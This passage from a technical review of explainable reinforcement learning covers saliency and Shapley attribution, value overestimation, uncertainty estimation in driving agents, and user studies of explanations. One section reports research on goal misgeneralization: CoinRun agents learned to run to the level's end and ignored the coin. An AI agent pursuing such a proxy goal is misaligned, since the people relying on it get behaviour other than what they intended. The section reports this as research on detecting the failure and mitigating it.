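*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in chess. In one position, the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. The trap works because a white knight protects the bishop. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move much worse. So earlier methods that measure the change in Q(s,a) or V(s) highlight the white queen too.

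Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), makes two corrections. The first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ exp Q(s,a)

Here â is the chosen action. SARFA removes a feature, recalculates the share, and records how much it falls as Δp. If every action's value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero, so a piece like the queen should score low. With only two actions, P depends only on the value margin. For the car in the last row of the table, lengthening the gap lowers the share for slowing from 0.81 to 0.43.

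The second correction concerns the other actions. SARFA calculates their shares again without the chosen action and measures how much removing the feature changes those shares, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It then combines the two parts:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

Saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

SARFA gives a feature a high score only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action and leaves the values of the others in roughly the same proportions. In the chess position, removing a certain black pawn raises the value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the one Stockfish played, so the pawn gets a low score.

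That pawn may be what someone wants to know about, though. Suppose the invented car could also overtake, but a vehicle beside it lowers the value of overtaking to −8. Without that vehicle, overtaking would be worth 1.8, more than the 1.4 for slowing down, so the vehicle explains why the car slowed down and didn't overtake. But SARFA's second correction cuts the vehicle's score from 0.62 to 0.21, because removing the vehicle mainly changes the value of an action the car didn't take. For a contrastive explanation, it seems better to directly attribute the difference between the two actions' values to parts of the scene.

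SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward, even though the units don't affect how the agent drives. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the gap's score from 0.56 to 0.98. The values that Sakib and colleagues published differ by a few thousandths between actions, so the actions' shares would be almost equal whatever was on the road.

Puri and colleagues compared the methods on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces, and SARFA's maps matched their markings best. Chess players also solved more puzzles with those maps than without them. Agreement with experts is good evidence that a map is sensible, but an engine can find the right move for reasons an expert wouldn't give.

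### The level and the choice in one network

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a separation between level and choice into the agent itself. Their dueling network is a DQN that splits into two branches. One branch outputs a single number, V, and the other outputs a number A for each action. The network then combines them:

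Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A over all actions

A state's overall value can be far larger than the differences between the values of its actions. For an agent trained on Seaquest with an ordinary single-branch network, the average state value was about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04 on average. An attribution of one action's value in that game would therefore mostly explain the state's value rather than the choice of action.

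Wang and colleagues made gradient maps of both branches for the racing game Enduro. With no car in front, the V branch was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the displayed score. The A branch was barely sensitive to the image until a car was immediately ahead, when it became sensitive to that car. One would hope for this in a driving agent, since distant traffic affects how well the race will go and a car just ahead affects which way to steer.

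However, they show only two moments. The network also subtracts the average of A, so its V branch equals the average of all the action values, which can differ from the state value. In the invented car example, as the truck brakes harder and p rises from 0.06 to 0.20, the state value stays at 1.4 but the average falls from 1.353 to 0.66. The braking would therefore appear in the map of the V branch even though the state value had not changed. The gradient of the difference between two A outputs would avoid this problem, because it equals the gradient of the value margin.

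### Prediction, action and performance

Even an accurate attribution of a value may not answer someone's question. Beechey and colleagues show why with a two-by-two grid. The goal lies to the north, every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. Going north has a value of 8 from the lower squares and 9 from the upper ones, and it is the best action in every square.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's position would predict 8.5 for going north. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the observer already knows the column. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5. But an agent that couldn't observe its row would still go north and receive the same reward, so the row contributes nothing to its performance.

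Using a margin helps only partly. If walls simply stop the agent, going north is better than going east by 1 from all four squares, so the row contributes nothing to the margin between them. Going north is better than going south by 1 from the lower row and by 2 from the upper one, so the row contributes −0.5 to that margin, even though it never changes which action the agent chooses.

Conversely, a feature can matter to the agent's choice of action without changing the predicted value. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so its predicted value is always 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. Yet when the opponent has two in a row, an agent that can't see those two marks may fail to block them and lose.

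To measure performance, Beechey and colleagues hide an input from the agent in one state. The agent then chooses an action using its usual policy's probabilities, averaged over all the states that match what it can still observe. After that it behaves normally, and the researchers calculate its expected return. Giving the agent more information sometimes lowered this return. In a taxi game, for example, a taxi that could observe the destination but not the waiting passenger was more likely to drive to the destination too early.

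An input can also affect an agent's action without affecting its performance. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, where both routes are equally good. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate calculations to explain the agent's action, its expected return and its prediction of that return.

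### Attribution on the road

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) explains the actions of a DDPG agent trained to drive efficiently along a single lane with changing speed limits and no other cars. Each action is a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). The paper calculates SHAP values for this action, which is the actor's output, and plots them as colours along the whole drive. Red marks inputs that increased acceleration, and blue marks inputs that reduced it.

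At 270 metres, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second under a new limit of 33.3 and accelerated fully. The calculation starts from a base of 0.08, the output when no inputs are known. The speed limit adds 1.45, the car's speed subtracts 0.78, and the remaining inputs bring the total to 1. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent accelerated mainly because of the high speed limit.

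This explains the chosen acceleration directly, but it doesn't show what the agent expected to gain. The reward penalised slow driving, energy use, jerky acceleration and speeding, and any of these could explain why the speed limit influenced the action. To find out, a researcher would have to apply Shapley values to the difference between the critic's values for accelerating and for holding speed, ideally with a separate value for each reward term.

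The study also found that the speed limit after next had little influence. But the test drive never had two changes of limit within the agent's 150-metre range. Without a second change in range, the simulator gives the limit after next the same speed as the next one, so this input added no information on this drive. A route with two changes close together would be a fairer test.

Attribution methods can disagree about which other cars influence a driving agent. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) combined a timeline of each episode with frame-by-frame views and statistics over many frames. According to SHAP values, the distance to the second-closest vehicle usually influenced the agent's action most, followed by the distance to the third-closest. During overtaking, the agent's own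 lane position also mattered. The network's attention weights, however, were concentrated on the vehicles nearest to the agent.

Bellotti and colleagues attribute this difference to the network's structure, because its first layer calculates the attention and the deeper layers make the decision. They interpret the wider range of the SHAP values as a sign that the agent anticipates traffic. That is plausible, but the wider range could also come from how the SHAP values are calculated. The second-closest vehicle can never be closer than the closest one, so a calculation that varies their distances independently will include impossible scenes. Moving only the second-closest vehicle in the simulator, while keeping it second-closest, would show whether the agent's action depends on it.

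They also found from the timeline that the agent failed to overtake the last two vehicles near the end of an episode, arguably because no other vehicle remained ahead of those two to serve as a reference. *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver* (2022) likewise analyses a large set of the agent's decisions statistically. A pattern across thousands of decisions is much less likely to result from one odd frame.

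### Buzzsaws and coins

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced changes in an agent's state value to particular objects. The actor-critic agent plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the state value is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

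"Understanding RL Vision" uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The method captures effects that a single gradient would miss, and the contributions it assigns add up to the difference in estimated value between the baseline and the input. The paper applies it to a layer inside the network and groups the results into features, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The resulting display shows whether each object in the scene raises or lowers the estimated value.

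The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped too far and hit it. The researchers found other errors by looking for unusually large differences between expected and actual results, which is similar to searching a trace for spikes in δ. At one point the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the buzzsaw feature had responded to the agent's own crouching character. The error was too brief to change the agent's actions, but someone looking only at the trace would have inferred sudden danger.

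These cases were hand-picked, but Hilton and colleagues also tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature and running the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This shows that the feature mattered for avoiding buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the feature wasn't the network's only way of detecting them. The edit also doesn't show that a drop in value makes the agent jump, because the actor uses the same layer.

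The researchers warn against relying too much on whether an attribution is positive or negative. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total would be the same, but in the second case the wall would appear to be bad for the agent. The researchers also trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its value rose smoothly through each level, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level lasted.

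### Moving the bricks

Many attributions are saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, and researchers have drawn confident conclusions from them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The claim about Enduro had no such evidence.

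Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, a map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should still highlight the tunnel when it moves sideways. But when the researchers moved the bricks or mirrored the whole scene, the highlighting did not consistently follow the tunnel.

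In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score, so the agent might have been using it as a guide. The researchers changed the score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, and how much less depended on the change. The highlighting stayed much the same, so its strength was a poor measure of how much the score affected the agent. Enemies near the player also seemed more prominent on the maps, but measurements showed a weak relationship at most, and moving the enemies closer had no consistent effect.

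These results cast doubt on how people interpreted the maps more than on the maps themselves. A map can correctly show that blurring the tunnel changes the network's output in one frame. But the claim that the agent aims at tunnels covers many frames, and the agent may have learned about tunnels in only one place. The experiments used one type of agent, and the maps didn't show value margins. Even so, a margin map of a scene with a braking truck would need the same test before anyone could claim that the car "responds to braking trucks".

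Recent work mostly accepts this criticism. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency maps for these agents as mainly exploratory and calls for systematic measurement. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes checking attributions against a simulation of the Atari console whose workings are fully known, because nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's decision.

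*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds the distinction into a benchmark based on Crafter, an open-world survival game. Its explanation system can use SHAP values and HIGHLIGHTS clips, which count as useful but possibly noisy. The system may verify an explanation only with tools that check the agent's actual decisions, such as editing the state and observing what the agent does. A language model then tries to predict the agent's decision in a new state from the explanation alone.

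The invented car's explanation would be easy to check in this way. The gap's Shapley value of 0.990 suggests that the gap matters, but the table gives a more precise prediction. With a long gap behind the same braking truck, the margin should be −0.302 and the car should keep its speed. A researcher could set up that scene in the simulator and watch what the car does.

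## Are the values accurate, and do they produce the action?

If the car keeps its speed in that scene, the sign of the margin was right. The result wouldn't confirm the size of the margin, because the car would keep its speed at −0.302, −0.01 or any other negative number. To check the size, a researcher has to compare the action values with the returns that would actually follow. That comparison wouldn't show whether the values produced the action.

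An estimated value can be badly wrong and still produce the action. The lucky car had only ever passed the truck cleanly, and it estimated the value of keeping speed at 1.9, when the true value was −0.08. The car kept its speed because of that estimate, so an explanation that reported it would be faithful. Conversely, an actor-critic agent's critic may estimate the value of every action correctly while its actor chooses without using those estimates.

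### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose the invented car is at the crossing point, where keeping speed and slowing are both worth 1.4. Its network's estimate for each action is off by 0.5, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for keeping speed | Estimate for slowing | Higher estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
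| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each action's estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two estimates is 1.65 on average. Q-learning uses the higher estimate in its training target, so at γ = 0.9 the target for the preceding action is 0.225 too high on average. These errors accumulate over a drive. If every maximum were 0.01 too high, an agent with γ = 0.99 would eventually overestimate its values by about 1.

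The last column matters more for explanations. The two actions are equally good, but their estimates differ by 0.5 on average, and the agent always picks the one with the higher estimate. An agent that chooses this way tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates, so its value trace will tend to exaggerate how much better the chosen action was.

The problem usually grows with the number of actions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider m equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

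(m − 1) / (m + 1)

That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.71 for six, which is how many actions the truck trained by Hoel and colleagues had. An equal error in every action's value would leave the margins unchanged, but in practice the error differs between states and actions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN agents on 49 Atari games and compared the agents' value estimates with the discounted returns they went on to collect. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates became extremely high during training. In Pong, the agent played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

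Their solution, Double DQN, splits the maximum into two steps. The network in training picks the next action, and the frozen copy that DQN already uses for its targets estimates that action's value. If the two networks had independent errors, the copy's error for the chosen action would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the average in the example above would be 1.4. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns than DQN's. It also played better. Its median score across the games was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

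But the frozen copy is only an older version of the same network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two sets of action values, each supplying the other's targets. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored 31% higher overall. When they put the two sets in completely separate networks, the values were often too low, and the improvement in score shrank to 23%. The version that overestimated least was therefore not the highest scorer, so choosing an agent by its score may not give the one with the most accurate values.

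### Actions the agent rarely tries

A contrastive explanation also needs the value of an action the agent rejected, which is usually less reliable than the value of the action it chose. The network learns from the results of the actions the agent takes. If it overestimates the value of a neglected action, the agent will take that action and the results will lower the estimate. If it underestimates the value, the agent avoids the action and rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

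Suppose the chance of a collision is 2%, so keeping speed is worth 1.702 and slowing is worth 1.4. The car's estimates are correct, but it keeps its speed and crashes. With a learning rate of 0.1, this one crash lowers its estimate for keeping speed to 0.732, so it starts slowing instead. Raising the estimate above 1.4 again would take nine passes at speed without a crash. If exploration makes the car keep its speed on one approach in 20, those nine passes will take about 180 approaches. If training stops before then, the trace will show slowing ahead by up to 0.668, although keeping speed is better by 0.302.

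Neural networks add another source of error, because they have to estimate values for states they have never encountered. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves to exact action values at a limited number of states. The errors were larger where those states were further apart. A more flexible curve matched every known value but was less accurate between them.

The 2018 truck study included a second agent that chose only when to change lane. By the end of training, it changed lane in about 1% of its decisions in test drives. During training, however, Hoel and colleagues had it pick one of its three actions at random at least 10% of the time, and two of the three were lane changes. If it otherwise behaved as it did in the tests, about seven in eight of its lane changes late in training were random. Most of the evidence about lane changes therefore came from exploration,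 which happened at arbitrary moments. Very few of these lane changes would have occurred in the situation a passenger might ask about, such as being stuck behind a slow car while a fast one approaches in the next lane.

### Checking the values by rollout

In a simulator, a researcher can measure what a rejected action would have been worth. They save the state at the moment of the decision and force the agent to take one of the actions. The agent's policy then takes over again, with exploration off, and the researcher adds up the discounted rewards to get the return. This is called a rollout. They run many rollouts for each action from the same saved state, varying the random behaviour of the other traffic, and average the returns for each action. They can then compare these averages with the agent's estimates, and the differences between the averages with the agent's value margins.

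The number of rollouts needed depends on how close the decision was. At p = 0.06, keeping speed returns 1.9 in most rollouts and −8 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 2.35. After 100 rollouts, the average still has a standard error of about 0.24, more than twice the true margin of 0.094. It takes about 2,500 rollouts to reduce the standard error to half the margin. At p = 0.20, where the margin is 1.48, about 30 rollouts are enough. The moments when an agent switches actions therefore take the most rollouts to check. Using the same random traffic for both actions can reduce the number needed, because much of the chance variation cancels out.

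The rollouts also have to cover the same time span as the estimates. The truck's values could be as high as 100 because its training treated each drive as endless, but a test drive lasted only 32 seconds at top speed and could return at most 27.5. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest a large overestimate, so the researcher would have to lengthen the simulated road first.

The Atari measurements are a less demanding version of this check. Van Hasselt and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues both compared estimates with returns while the agents played normally, so their results cover only the actions the agents took. Errors for rejected actions can be much larger, as they were in the small taxi game.

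### Flagging uncertain values

Some agents can estimate, while they drive, how reliable their values are. *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience, but it can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome. For example, keeping speed at p = 0.06 will still return either 1.9 or −8, however well the invented car learns.

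To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Hoel trains an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all estimate the same action values. Each network has its own memory, which stores a random selection of the agent's experiences. Each network also adds to its estimates the output of its own second network, which is randomly initialised and never changes. Training compensates for these random additions where there is plenty of experience, so the networks agree there but continue to differ where there is little. The agent takes the action with the highest average value, and the spread between the networks' estimates shows how uncertain that value is.

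To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, Hoel uses a network that learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. In the truck example, the returns from slowing would have no spread, while those from keeping speed would have a standard deviation of 2.35. A third version combines the two methods in an ensemble of distributions. In every version, a simple backup policy takes over if the uncertainty exceeds a set limit.

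Hoel tested these agents at a simulated intersection where obstacles hid some of the other traffic. The backup policy stopped the car before the intersection if there was still room to do so. Here are some of the results, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test drives each:

| Agent | Limit on uncertainty | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble | none | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
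| Distribution | none | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Distribution | aleatoric, moderate | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Distribution | aleatoric, strict | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Combined | aleatoric only | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Combined | same aleatoric limit, plus epistemic | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The last two rows show that adding a limit on epistemic uncertainty removed the remaining collisions and took only 1.7 seconds longer, even though the test traffic was the same kind as the training traffic. Hoel suggests that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them continue to differ. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, also found that an ensemble detected rare situations within the training traffic as well as unfamiliar ones.

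These limits apply to the value of one action, but a contrastive explanation depends on the margin between two actions' values. The ten networks in an ensemble might give different estimates of how well the drive will go, yet all estimate that slowing is better by about 0.1. It would be more useful to calculate the margin in each network separately and report, for example, that slowing had the higher value in nine of the ten. Even ten out of ten wouldn't prove that slowing was better, because the networks learn from the same simulator and a training rule that tends to overestimate affects all of them.

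### When a DQN doesn't take the highest-valued action

In a plain DQN with exploration off, the values produce the action by design. In driving systems, however, a separate safety layer commonly checks a planned trajectory before the vehicle carries it out, as Hoel and colleagues note in the 2018 truck study.

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes a case where the agent didn't take its highest-valued action. The researchers trained a truck with an ensemble of ten networks on a motorway where the other vehicles travelled at 15 to 35 metres per second. They then put a stationary vehicle in its lane, 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the lane beside it. While the truck was still far away, keeping its speed had the highest value but would have led to a crash. As soon as the stopped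 vehicle came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, the uncertainty exceeded the limit, and the truck braked hard and stopped in time. An ordinary DQN also braked, but too late to avoid a collision.

A trace of average values alone would make the hard braking look like a mistake. A faithful explanation would be that the truck braked because its values for this situation were too uncertain to use. To give that explanation, a researcher needs a log of the uncertainty and the limit as well as the action values. This study measured uncertainty as the spread between the networks divided by their average value, which can be large just because the average is close to zero. Hoel's thesis avoids this problem by using the variance of the estimates instead.

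Some of a vehicle's movements don't come from the current values. A lane change in the 2020 study took four seconds, and the truck couldn't abort it, although it made a new decision every second. The values at the start explain why the lane change began, but the values two seconds later don't explain why the truck is still moving sideways. In the 2018 agent that chose only lane changes, a standard car-following formula controlled the speed. The agent's action values could explain why the vehicle moved left, but not why it slowed down behind another vehicle.

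### Actors trained with a critic, and without one

The ship agent was trained with DDPG, which adjusts the actor so that the critic assigns higher values to its actions. The values therefore helped to produce the policy, but the finished actor chooses each action without using them. The critic also changes throughout training, so the final version, which a researcher would use for an explanation, differs from the versions that guided most of the actor's training.

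The actor may have been trained on other things too. Besides the penalty for using the rudder, Yoshioka and Hashimoto gave their ship's actor one for changing its action abruptly from one moment to the next. Such penalties can move the action away from the one the critic rates highest. Suppose a car's critic values a braking strength b at

Q(b) = 1.4 − 0.1(b − 3)²

The critic's value is highest at a braking strength of b = 3. The car is currently braking at a strength of 1, and the actor's training also includes a smoothness penalty of 0.1(b − 1)². With that penalty included, the actor does best at b = 2, where the critic's value is 1.3. It would therefore be wrong to say that the car braked at 2 because that strength had the highest value. A researcher can detect this kind of error by calculating the critic's values for a range of braking strengths and comparing the highest-valued strength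 with the one the actor chooses. A difference could come from a smoothness penalty, as here, or from an actor that hasn't fully learned to follow its critic.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another actor-critic method, usually has a critic that estimates only the state value, so it provides no separate values for slowing and keeping speed. With a simulator, a researcher can approximate them by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. For the invented car at p = 0.06, this gives the same 1.306 and 1.4 as before. However, the researcher calculated these values, and the actor did not use them to choose an action.

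Other methods train a policy with no critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the policy several times from the same starting point and compares each result with the group's average. If four approaches to the truck return 1.9, 1.9, 1.4 and −8, the average is −0.7. Training makes the actions in the first three more likely and those in the fourth less likely. When it ends, only the policy remains, and there are no learned values to plot. A researcher could still estimate values by rollout or train a critic afterwards. Those values could accurately describe what each action leads to, but they played no part in training the policy. (Critics haven't disappeared from driving, as the *DriveZero* agent from 2026 shows.)

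### An actor and a critic that learn different things

An actor and a critic can learn from the same games and still respond differently to a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with PPO agents in CoinRun, the game of coins and buzzsaws. In the training levels, the coin that gave the reward was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

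The researchers then examined the critic's state values in 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So far, the actor and critic seem to agree, since both respond to the end of the level and not to the coin.

To separate what the actor had learned from what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed those values would stay there, or come back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

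The explanation "the agent moved right because it expected more reward there" would have fitted every training level. It fails beyond the wall, where the agent keeps moving right even as the critic's value estimate falls. No training level contained a wall the agent could run through, so this failure doesn't show that actors and critics disagree in ordinary play. But people are especially likely to want an explanation when something unusual happens, and agreement under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of agreement in unusual cases.

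More varied training can help. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average return can still produce an agent with the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Because these situations are rare, a random sample of ordinary drives may also miss them, so researchers have to construct them deliberately, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

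### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One test is to change a single feature of the scene and check whether the margin and the action change together. In the four scenes used for attribution, the margin in favour of slowing is 1.48 with a short gap behind a braking truck and −0.302 with a long gap. If a critic gives those values but its actor slows in both scenes, the margin doesn't explain why the actor slowed.

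Varying the gap in small steps is better than comparing only two scenes. If the critic's margin changes sign at 32 metres and the actor starts to slow at 31, the critic's values predict the actor's behaviour almost everywhere. If the actor instead starts to slow at 45 metres, they predict the wrong action for every gap between 32 and 45. With a plain DQN, the two distances are the same by design, so any difference points to a safety filter, another controller or an error in the log.

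Even if the margin and the action always change together, the values may not produce the action. An actor and a critic trained on the same drives could each have learned to respond to a short gap. To test the causal link, a researcher has to alter the values while leaving the scene unchanged. At p = 0.06, the invented car slows because keeping speed is worth 1.306 and slowing 1.4. If the researcher adds 0.2 to the value of keeping speed, the results should depend on the type of agent:

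| Finished agent | Effect of adding 0.2 to the value of keeping speed |
|---|---|
| DQN | It keeps its speed |
| DQN with a safety filter | It keeps its speed only if the filter allows it |
| Actor with a separate critic | No change |
| Policy trained without a critic | There is no value to alter |

The researcher should alter the critic's final output, because changing a layer that the critic shares with the actor could affect the action directly. Some systems, such as *DriveZero* with its optional search, also use the critic while driving, so altering it could change what the car does.

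If altering the critic has no effect on a trained actor, the values may still have shaped the actor during training. To test that, a researcher could train a second agent with an altered critic, such as one that omits collision penalties. If the new actor no longer slows behind the truck, the collision part of the values probably led the original actor to learn this behavior. This experiment takes much more computation, and because it produces a different agent, it is better suited to explaining a general habit than a single decision. For a single decision, a researcher can safely write that the critic estimated a higher return for slowing and that the actor slowed, but should connect the two with "because" only if the values had a role in choosing the action.

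## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

An explanation of why a car slowed can be correct without being useful for understanding the car. A passenger may want to predict whether the car will slow behind the next truck, a buyer may want to know whether it puts safety before speed, and an engineer may need to find out why it brakes too late at one junction. All of them may also feel that they understand the car, and this feeling is the easiest to measure because researchers only have to ask about it.

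Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such self-ratings aren't enough and that researchers should also test what people can do with an explanation. One test they describe is to have people predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score, but people can sometimes guess the action, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Another is to have people identify the agent's goal. This covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, but researchers have to train several agents with different rewards, and the explanation mustn't give the goal away. Researchers can also ask people what would have to change in the scene for the agent to act differently, which is close to what an engineer asks when looking for a fault.

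### Guessing a Pac-Man agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal. It used four DQN agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned a reward of 1 for every dot it ate. Another earned 1 for every energy pill and for every ghost it ate while the pill's effect lasted. A third earned 0.5 for each time step it stayed alive, and the fourth lost 0.5 for each step, so it did best by getting caught quickly.

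The researchers recruited adults in North America and the UK online. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose which of the four goals that agent had. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Accuracy |
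|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A text and a chart of the rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The videos worked best. They show what the agent went on to do and contain no action values. Participants still often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted ghosts, because both spend much of their time eating things in a maze.

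The expected-reward summaries, which came from an agent with a separate output for each future step, mainly helped people identify the dying agent. They identified it 50.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other three agents combined. Only the dying agent has negative rewards, so a chart below zero must belong to it. The other agents' charts are all positive, so to tell them apart a reader has to work out that a steady 0.5 means survival, frequent rewards mean dots, and occasional ones mean pills and ghosts.

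Many participants probably didn't use even the negative sign. They averaged 35%. Someone who looked only at the sign, and guessed among the other three goals whenever the chart was positive, would have averaged 50%, identifying the dying agent every time and each of the others a third of the time.

Descriptions of the next action also did well for one agent. Participants identified the survival agent's goal 46.5% of the time, and the other agents' goals close to 25% of the time. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers across all agents, so they would have been right about the survival agent 36% of the time even if they had learned nothing from the descriptions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

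With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps, because knowing which pieces matter to the best move helps a player find it. Knowing which parts of a maze influence the agent's next turn helps much less in working out the agent's goal, and it can mislead people who assume a highlighted ghost is a target when the agent is avoiding it.

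According to the paper's abstract, only one method did better than chance. The results support this only if it means better than chance for every goal, which was true only of the videos. With the expected-reward summaries, participants gave 140 correct answers out of 400 across all four goals, and guessing would give about 100. Chance would typically move that number by about 9, so the extra 40 are unlikely to be luck, even allowing for each person giving four of the answers. About 25 of those 40 concern the dying agent. The 115 correct answers with next-action descriptions are much closer to what guessing could produce. Towers and colleagues don't report a statistical test against chance for any method.

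### Confident and wrong

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. This table combines the two lowest ratings and the two highest, and gives the share of correct answers in each group:

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 38% of 37 answers | 49% of 92 | 57% of 271 |
| Expected rewards | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 180 |
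| Next action | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 28% of 220 |
| SARFA | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 188 |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. With next-action descriptions, people were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were correct.

Self-rated understanding was no better as a guide to accuracy. After finishing each kind of explanation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos averaged 3.56 and the next-action descriptions 3.50, although accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the descriptions than with the videos. Expected rewards came second for accuracy but last for understanding, at 3.01. A developer who chose between next-action descriptions and expected rewards by asking people which they preferred would have picked the descriptions, which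 were less informative. This isn't very surprising, since "Pac-Man will move left" is easier to understand than a chart of 40 expected rewards, even though understanding one move is different from understanding the agent.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a smaller study in which people's preferences also did not fully match their performance. Twenty participants answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They answered better with a new kind of summary than with a flowchart-style baseline, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the new summary.

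The Pac-Man percentages don't show which method is best, because each method was tested in only one format. The similar situations may have scored highest partly because they were shown as videos, and a better chart might have raised the score for expected rewards. Several participants wrote that the survey or the explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues say that in a repeat study they would improve the descriptions, ask more questions per method and add attention checks.

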